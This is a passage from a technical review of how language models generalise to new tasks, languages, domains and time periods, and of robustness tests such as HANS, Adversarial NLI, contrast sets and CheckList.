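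Zhang and colleagues attribute the success to every call being "locally in-distribution", meaning that the model only sees familiar kinds of input even when the whole task is new. But they use the term for any prompt that a model can reasonably respond to, and they don't check whether similar prompts were in its training data. They found that accuracy on the small labelling jobs was about as high in the long tasks as in the short ones. This supports the idea that the harness turns a hard problem into easy ones, but not that the easy ones are in-distribution in the usual sense.

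## Does skill carry over to new tasks, languages, subjects and periods?

Fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems may also improve its programming (positive transfer) or make it worse at following instructions (negative transfer). Researchers usually know what is in the fine-tuning data but not everything in the pretraining data, so they may have measured how the test data differ from the fine-tuning data but only assumed that they differ from the pretraining data.

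### From multitask training to instructions

Hupkes and colleagues describe how the usual test of transfer between tasks has changed along with the models. In multitask learning, researchers train one model on several tasks and test whether learning one helps with the others. Once pretraining became common, they instead tested how well a pretrained model could adapt to each task through fine-tuning, generally using a random split. With in-context learning, the model gets the new task in a prompt. If the prompt has no solved examples, researchers call the test "zero-shot".

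Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions, gave experimenters back some control over which tasks a model has trained on. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) groups datasets into clusters by type of task, fine-tunes a model on all the clusters except one, and tests it on the one left out. For a test of natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the fine-tuning data contain no inference datasets. The resulting model, FLAN, has 137 billion parameters and beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in zero-shot tests. Adding more clusters to the fine-tuning data improved performance on unseen tasks, but only large enough models benefited from instruction tuning. Victor Sanh and colleagues tested their model T0 with the same design.

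The experimenters removed the test tasks from the fine-tuning data, but they only assumed that the tasks were new to the pretrained model. A large web corpus surely includes arguments in which someone points out that one statement contradicts another. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning helps to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, but Hupkes and colleagues found that few studies did this.

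### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than supervised fine-tuning?

Much of the recent work on transfer between tasks compares two ways of training a pretrained model further, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model under one rule and tested it under another. In their card game, the model gets four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learns to give directions such as "north" and is then tested with directions such as "left".

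With the new card values, the success rate rose from 11.5% to 15.0% after reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

This is a covariate shift because the prompt always states the current rule. But the sentence explaining the rule is the same in every training prompt, so a model can ignore it and still get every training example right.

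Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that this explains much of the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" in the training prompts, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some test prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the familiar names and none with the numbers. The model could still solve most of the numbered puzzles, but it answered with the names from its training data. When the researchers kept the numbers in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names, it succeeded on 93%.

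They therefore replaced the names of the moves with random words in each training example. In some versions, the examples also included written reasoning.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Supervised, answers only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
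| Supervised, with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the names solved the problem of renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed examples of reasoning. These results show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a model that ignores its instructions, but they are weaker evidence that it is better than reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from another model trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and the comparison did not test reinforcement learning with varied names. Lin and colleagues also picked the version of each model that did best on average across the tests. In the card game with five cards instead of four, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 37% of the time after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best supervised method.

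### From mathematics to other subjects

Other experiments test a larger change than a new name for a move, by training a model only on mathematics and testing it on quite different tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems using either supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On four tests that need little reasoning, the average score was 45.7% before training, 53.2% after reinforcement learning and 21.1% after supervised fine-tuning on long written reasoning.

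Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such supervised training had been too short. When they trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics examples for one pass, they also found weak transfer. With eight passes, scores on many other tests first fell, then recovered and rose above their starting level. The table compares the two studies on the tests they share (percentages).

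| Test | Huan: before | Huan: supervised | Huan: reinforcement | Ren: before | Ren: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 54.7 | 72.8 |

Longer training did not help every model equally. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved in programming only from 29.1% to 31.0%, and InternLM2.5-20B got worse at following instructions. Training on poorer solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score to 20.4%. Training the same model on long reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues think that habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake carry over between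 subjects. Training on long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

A fair comparison of the two methods must also give them similar amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes several attempts at each problem, while many supervised datasets contain one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 correct solutions transferred less well. The two methods did about equally well when the supervised data was increased to about 138,000 solutions, to match the number of attempts used in reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers, but including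 them helped, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were correct.

The best supervised model did better than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but 90% of its training solutions came from the reinforcement learning model and 10% from a larger model. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but this experiment still required running reinforcement learning first.

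Some of the scores in these studies are too low to be explained by a loss of knowledge. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should get about half of them right, yet Huan and colleagues' supervised model scored 2.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one of Hou and colleagues' supervised models scored 1.1%. The models most likely stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring program could parse. That is a problem for users who need a fixed format, but it is different from forgetting how to reason. It also makes the advantage of reinforcement learning look larger than it is, since the model trained that way scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro.

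Conversely, a model may gain points simply by learning the expected format. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. The survey also reports that some published gains over the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning came from software bugs. After researchers fixed the bugs, the usual sequence did best.

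Reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised fine-tuning when the supervised training was short, used a single fixed prompt or contained only one solution per problem. Much of this advantage disappeared when experimenters changed these conditions. On this evidence, the claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises is too strong.

### Why "a new task" is hard to define

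Chu and colleagues' test changes the value of three cards, while FLAN's leaves a whole family of datasets out of training. Both test transfer to something the model did not practise, but few people would call the first a new task. Hupkes and colleagues, by contrast, note that even learning where "any" may occur in a sentence can be treated as a task of its own, within the larger task of predicting text.

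Tasks with different names may need the same skill, so a different name doesn't show that a task is new. Suppose a model is trained on questions such as "Does the passage say that the shop was closed?" Answering them is close to judging whether "The shop was closed" follows from the passage, even if the first dataset is labelled "reading comprehension" and the second "inference". If the model does well on the second, it may have generalised only a little or not at all. Researchers have to decide which differences make a task new, and a result such as "20 of 25 unseen datasets" depends on their decision.

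### Training in one language and testing in others

To test transfer between languages, researchers typically take a model pretrained on many languages, fine-tune it on labelled examples in one, usually English, and test it on the same task in the others. Telmo Pires and colleagues did this in 2019 with Multilingual BERT. According to Hupkes and colleagues' summary, the model's skills transferred well even to languages with a different script, but less well between languages with different word orders, such as English and Japanese.

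In this design, the shift is between fine-tuning and test, and the experimenters know it exists because they chose the language of the labels. The model has already read a lot of text in the test language during pretraining, so a good score means that it can apply what it learned from English labels to a language it already knows.

*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) distinguishes this transfer of skills from the transfer of knowledge, in which a model learns a fact in one language and has to recall it in another. A model that learned to summarise English texts might also summarise German ones well, but be unable to answer a question in German about an event it had read about only in English.

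*ECLeKTic* (2025) tests knowledge of facts that are well known in only one language, using questions translated into 12 languages. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that are common in one language and rare in others. The shift is only assumed, because a fact missing from the Danish Wikipedia may still appear on a Danish news site.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) measures transfer between languages directly, by removing facts from the training data. Oji, Braun and colleagues took a model pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For one version of the model, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. For the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, for example, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned Einstein. The model then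 had to choose the right completion of each fact from five options, with wrong answers chosen to be plausible.

| Persian training data | Accuracy in Persian | On facts the model got right in English | On facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that contain both parts of a fact | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
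| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The fourth row gives the best estimate of transfer. Of the facts it got right in English, the model trained on Persian got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the model with no Persian training. On facts the model got wrong in English, training on Persian made almost no difference. The model carried some knowledge over from English, but it still got most of the facts it knew in English wrong in Persian. The last row rules out the smaller amount of text as the reason for the drop.

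In the third row, deleting only the sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton left a good deal of information in the corpus, probably because texts often spread a fact over several sentences. So a researcher who finds no sentence in a corpus that mentions both parts of a fact can't conclude that the fact is new to the model.

Transfer depended strongly on how often the subject appeared in the English data. For subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times, accuracy in Persian was close to that of the model with no Persian training. For those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, accuracy was 46% to 51%. Oji and colleagues also report less transfer for subjects from the Persian-speaking world (25.0%) than for others (41.5%). But the model knew only 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts in English, or about 24, so the 25.0% is about six correct answers.

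When Oji and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random, the model instead did better on the Persian-related facts (55.2% against 48.7%). With random alternatives, the model can often find the right answer just by associating a Persian name with an Iranian city. This is a reason to distrust high transfer scores from tests whose wrong answers are easy to rule out.

The models in this experiment have only 572 million parameters, and English and Persian use different scripts and share little vocabulary, so transfer may be greater in larger models trained on more similar languages. But Oji and colleagues cite the ECLeKTic results as evidence that larger models recall more facts overall without becoming much better at transferring them between languages.

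The effect of a change of language is harder to isolate for reasoning. Hou and colleagues' tests outside mathematics included C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score from 40.1% to 43.6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the score ranged from 28.2% to 53.8% depending on the source of the solutions, with no clear pattern. Qwen's developers had already pretrained the model on a lot of Chinese text, so these scores can't show whether the model learned to reason in one language and applied that skill in another.

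### New subjects and styles

"Domain" has no precise definition because texts differ in several ways at once and researchers divide them differently. Fiction and government documents differ in genre, biomedical articles and film reviews in subject, and telephone calls and letters in medium. A telephone call about a prescription is close to a biomedical article in subject but closer to other telephone calls in style, and nothing in the texts determines which similarity should define the domain.

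Researchers usually train a model on one dataset and test it on another for the same task. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tried to choose the datasets more systematically for BOSS, a benchmark they published in 2023. It covers five tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering, with one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources for each. They measured how similar the datasets were in meaning and looked for test datasets that were unlike the training data and on which a trained model did worse. They found that five methods designed to improve robustness did not do much better than ordinary fine-tuning. Small fine-tuned models did better than large language models on data similar to the fine-tuning data, but large models with a few examples in the prompt did better on the other datasets.

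BOSS measures the shift between fine-tuning and test data, but not between pretraining and test data. This matters for its comparison with large language models, whose pretraining data may well include texts like those in the test sets. Yuan and colleagues also chose datasets on which performance dropped, so the average drop in BOSS is a poor guide to how much performance usually falls on a new domain.

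A later study, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses a broader notion of domain. It divides 16 benchmarks into mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law and finance. In GenBench's taxonomy, these three domains could equally well count as different tasks. Hu and colleagues compared 18 published models with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

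These averages are not very informative because the individual results vary so much. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training domains, but eight also got worse inside them. Two models gained 25 and 30 points in their own domain, and without them the average gain there disappears. The published models also differ in their training data and methods.

In a more controlled test, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time, after removing any overlap with the test sets. Training on mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered it by 1.8 points across the other domains. Programming also improved, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tests. They conclude that gains carry over when two domains need similar reasoning. But when they repeated the training with a Llama model, accuracy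 outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

These findings seem to contradict those of Huan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped almost everywhere. The starting models may explain part of the difference. Huan and colleagues started with a base model that had no further training, and it may have gained many points just by learning to answer in the expected format. Hu and colleagues' main experiment started with a model that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger one, so it had less to gain in this way. Answer formats also seem to have affected Hu and colleagues' scores. On PubMedQA, where the answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe", a model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, both far below what guessing would achieve.

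### Text from another period

Researchers test generalisation over time by training a model on earlier texts and testing it on later ones. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models became worse at predicting text the further it lay beyond their training period. Making the models larger did not solve the problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on language models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918, adds that another group found similar losses on eight tasks in 2022. Further pretraining on newer text reversed only part of those losses.

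*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measures how web text changed between 2013 and 2025, using three large pretraining corpora that together cover those years. The mix of subjects, the mix of parts of speech and the average meaning of the documents (estimated with a separate model) moved steadily away from those of 2013. The change over time within one corpus could be as large as the difference between two corpora, so ignoring dates can hide a shift of that size. Some of the change reflects how the web pages were collected rather than how people write. In 2017, for instance, the organisation that collects them began to cover many more sites.

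They then pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's text and tested it on every other year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The loss is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability. If a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020, and one trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 3.0, the excess loss is 0.2. Subtracting the second loss, L(t, t), adjusts for text from some years being harder for any model to predict.

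In all three corpora, the excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It was also larger when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than the other way round. This makes sense, because people writing in 2020 still discussed the events of 2015, while those writing in 2015 couldn't have known about the events of 2020. Since Thomas and colleagues controlled the entire training set of each model, this is a measured shift, and the best evidence among these studies that time alone makes text harder to predict. However, they used small models and measured how well the models predicted text, not how accurately they answered questions.

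Results for larger models are less clear. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Both did better on questions about more recent news, but worse at predicting the citations in more recent scientific papers. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, so they were almost certainly all written before the models' training ended. These trends may come from changes in question difficulty, which can't be subtracted out because there is no model trained on each year to give an equivalent of L(t, t).

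Dates still help predict how a model will do on later data. Thomas and colleagues used the earlier scores of 19 open models on 12 dated datasets to predict the following year's scores. Predicting from the most recent year's score gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting from the mean of all past years. Fine-tuning on recent data can also help. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, examples from the latest year gave next-year accuracy 2.6 points higher than the same number of examples from all earlier years.

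Low accuracy on questions about recent events mainly shows when a model's training data end. *TiEBe* (2025) tests models on notable events from around the world and finds that accuracy drops for events from 2023 to 2025, while most models refuse to answer more often. The tested models' reported training data end in 2023 or 2024. A model without access to newer text lacks the information to say who won a later election, however well it generalises, so it is right to decline to answer. A fairer test of generalisation would put the new facts in the prompt and check whether the model can reason about them.

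Even the date when a model's training data end is often uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) criticises earlier work for using the model's release date, and finds that the data often end well before it. Many models also seem to have several partial cutoffs, from different phases of training. The cutoff a developer reports can be misleading too, because newer web collections contain many old pages, so a model may have been trained on little text about the last few months before that date. Researchers often rely on cutoff dates to keep test questions out of the training data, but unless they can inspect the data, they can only assume that a text was written after the cutoff.

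## How is robustness tested, and how does it differ from the other kinds?

If most restaurant reviews that mention parking happen to be negative, a model may learn to treat "parking" as a complaint and then misjudge "great food and easy parking". Robustness, as a kind of generalisation, means solving the task without relying on such spurious correlations.

Researchers use "robust" in two other ways. It can describe a model whose answers stay the same when something unimportant in the input changes, such as the spelling of a word. It can also describe a model that withstands deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for an input that will fool it. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that labels every review negative never changes its answer, even under attack, but it hasn't learned the task. A model that usually classifies reviews correctly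 may still misclassify one that contains an unusual typo.

### Guessing the answer from one sentence

Most research on spurious correlations in language uses natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The SNLI instructions gave "Two dogs are running through a field" as a premise, with these hypotheses:

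- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had relied on similar tricks. For entailments they often used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a detail. For contradictions they wrote "nobody" or described someone sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Even "cat" signalled contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs.

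A classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%. This shows that the data contain cues, but a model given both sentences need not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Items without helpful cues may also be harder for other reasons, but the gap suggests that the cues contributed substantially to the model's overall score of 86.5%.

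Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" doesn't solve the problem, because the word would then occur mostly in entailments and neutral hypotheses and become a cue for those instead. Each example is correct on its own, but the word is unevenly distributed across the labels. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 MultiNLI training examples. A model could get every such case wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy, which is one reason to report worst-group accuracy as well.

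Language models also leave cues in the hypotheses they write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the SNLI workers' instructions and trained classifiers on the resulting hypotheses alone. The classifiers scored 86% to 96%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity.

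### Three shortcuts in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI also learn shortcuts based on sentence structure. They built HANS, a test set in which three such shortcuts often give the wrong answer.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that the shortcut wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
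| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. The training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut.

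HANS has 30,000 items, and the shortcuts give the right answer for half of them. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, an early pretrained Transformer, got every item wrong that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed, so these shortcuts don't seem to explain their mistakes.

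Other experiments had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. BERT did very well on HANS after they added 30,000 examples of the same types to its training data.

Newer scores depend heavily on how researchers train the model. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinarily fine-tuned BERT gets about 10%, 1% and 5% of the non-entailments right for the three shortcuts, in the order of the table. A method designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts raises these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answer "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS items, so they can't have got more than about 55% right. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models on 128 MultiNLI examples. OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B scored 89% and 87% on MultiNLI but only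 59% and 62% on HANS. A result on one such test set need not hold for another.

GPT-4 did much better with only a prompt. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 got 100%, 74% and 80% of non-entailments right for the same three shortcuts. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI may therefore teach models shortcuts they could otherwise avoid, though GPT-4 also differs from the fine-tuned models in size and training.

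### Test sets written to fool a model

HANS covers only shortcuts that its designers thought of. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used crowd workers to look for weaknesses instead. A worker received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis, and tried again if the model answered correctly. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model. The researchers trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. In one example, the passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are used in hand-to-hand combat. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly judged that this followed from the passage.

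The resulting dataset is called ANLI. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 74%, 49% and 44% on the three rounds even after training on ANLI and three other datasets (guessing gives 33%). Current models do considerably better without training on the task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) reports an average over the three rounds of 75% for Qwen3.8-27B and 78% for Grok 4.7, compared with 56% for that RoBERTa model.

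A low score on ANLI is partly a result of how the test was built. The first-round test contained only examples that the first-round model had got wrong, so that model scored exactly zero on it, and similar models are likely to make some of the same errors.

### Contrast sets and checklists

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred not to use models when creating test items. They had experts edit existing items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, the argument that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against wearing uniforms, but it supports the edited claim that schools should ban them. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. An attacker, by contrast, looks for an edit that changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

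The table shows results for four of the ten datasets, in per cent. The measure varies between datasets.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against claims) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (working out who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
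| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Model performance fell more than human performance on every dataset, so the edited items are not simply harder. Gardner and colleagues also count how often a model gets every item in a set right. The model did so on 77.8% of the IMDb sets, close to the 79% expected if errors on originals and edits were independent (0.938 × 0.842), so the stricter measure adds little here. They point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit.

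Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea of a checklist from software testing. Their CheckList method has three kinds of test. They tried these on three commercial sentiment analysis systems and on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa.

| Kind of test | Example | Failure rates of the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 7% to 100% |
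| Invariance: the answer should stay the same | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 4% to 10% |
| Invariance | a random web address or username appears in a tweet | 7% to 25% |
| Directional expectation: the answer should not move the wrong way | adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 0% to 35% |

Only the invariance tests measure stability. Testers don't need to know the correct answers, so they can run these tests on any text. But a model that calls every review negative would pass them all, so a checklist also needs the other two kinds of test. BERT was 92.7% accurate on a standard sentiment test but failed 85% of the tests with a negation at the end.

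### Do current models still use the cues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from inference items and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing was left. If s is accuracy on the original items, s′ is accuracy on the altered ones and c is the accuracy of guessing, the share is

R = 100 × (s′ − c) / (s − c)

RoBERTa had an R of 72 on MultiNLI, meaning its accuracy fell only from 88% to about 73%. All the models except RoBERTa answered from prompts.

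| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | R without nouns | ANLI accuracy | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

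The models might have kept more of their performance on MultiNLI because they had memorised it. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the imitations (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free items (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more on the cue-free items. Memorisation can't explain this pattern, because none of the models had seen the items.

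This is strong evidence that current models can use the cues, but weaker evidence that they depend on them. Without nouns in the sentences, a model has little other information, so guessing "contradiction" from a "not" is reasonable. With intact sentences, the models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

The wording and format of a prompt can also affect a model's performance. The fine-tuned model that failed every Sokoban puzzle once the moves had new names is an extreme case. It was unstable, and it also relied on a spurious correlation, because the names had never varied in training.

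Format also affects scores because some models favour one answer whatever the input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of MultiNLI items with the original sentences and to 87% with the nouns removed. Judged by its raw answers, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing when the nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the preference for one answer by subtracting each answer's average score over all items, which raised the figure to 49%. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from this preference, so a fall in raw accuracy can overstate how much information a model has lost. They used one prompt template per task and note that another could change the absolute scores.

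Irrelevant details and superficial features can mislead a model too. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 answered 86% of ordinary inference items correctly, but only 54%, 67% and 70% on sets designed around shortcuts involving negation, position and style.

A model can also be too insensitive to changes in its input. BioASQ asks yes-or-no questions about biomedical passages. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages in 2026, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the answers in training. Such a model would look very stable under changes to the passage, even if a user had changed it to include new information.

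### Differences that a model cannot see

Developers who know how new data will differ from the training data can adjust for it, for example by importance weighting. Lin and colleagues argue in their February 2026 paper on omitted variables that such adjustments miss any relevant fact that the model's representation of the text leaves out.

The usual adjustment combines importance weights with predictions of the model's error, or loss, and is correct if either part is right. To allow for what it misses, Lin and colleagues add a margin:

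worst-case loss = adjusted loss + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν

- σ measures how badly the representation predicts the loss.
- ν measures how unequal the importance weights are. It is 1 if the representation shows no difference between the two datasets.
- C_Y measures how much the omitted facts would improve the prediction of the loss.
- C_D measures how much they would change the weights.
- ρ measures how closely those two effects go together.

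The data give σ and ν, but researchers have to assume a value for the product ρ C_Y C_D. Suppose the adjusted loss is 0.30, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.5. With a product of 0.1, the margin is 0.06 and the worst-case loss is 0.36. With a product of 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.60.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and on two altered versions of it. One changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed. The standard adjustment was too optimistic for both, especially when the reasoning had changed. The wider bound could match the true result, but the researchers already knew that result and could search for the product that gave it. A developer without labelled test data has to estimate the product, for instance by leaving out known features and measuring the effect.

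A poor estimate can hurt performance. When Lin and colleagues trained simple models to minimise the worst-case loss, performance on new data improved most when the product was about 0.8 for judging emotion and 0.06 for detecting hate speech, and larger values eventually made it worse. Like importance weighting, the method can't handle test texts that had no chance of appearing in the training data, and compositional tests deliberately use only such texts.

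### Accidental cues and deliberate gaps

In a compositional test such as SCAN, the experimenter decides what to leave out of training, whereas a robustness test usually targets a regularity that arose by accident when people collected the data. The sentences in HANS were written for the test, but crowd workers' habits had already made the shortcuts it targets useful in the training data. Hupkes and colleagues note that shifts in such accidental regularities are hard to spot. An experimenter therefore has to guess which cue a model might be using, and a good score rules out only the cues that the test covers.

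Still, one can sometimes describe a model's failure on a systematicity test as reliance on a spurious correlation. In SCAN's "jump" split, "jump" appears in training only as a command on its own, so a network could fit the data with the rule "if the command contains 'jump', write JUMP and stop". It would then fail on "jump twice", much as a model that links "not" with contradiction fails on an entailment example that contains "not".

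McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on examples like those in HANS but left out the ones in which a passive premise entailed the hypothesis. BERT then got every example of the omitted kind wrong. They explain that the training data still contained many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

The description doesn't account for the difference between SCAN results on "jump" and "turn left". Lake and Baroni also showed "turn left" only on its own in training, so an equally simple false rule, "write LTURN and stop", fitted those examples. Yet the best networks did well on longer commands with "turn left" and failed on nearly all of those with "jump". The accidental regularity was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that commands such as "walk left" also trained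 the networks to write LTURN.

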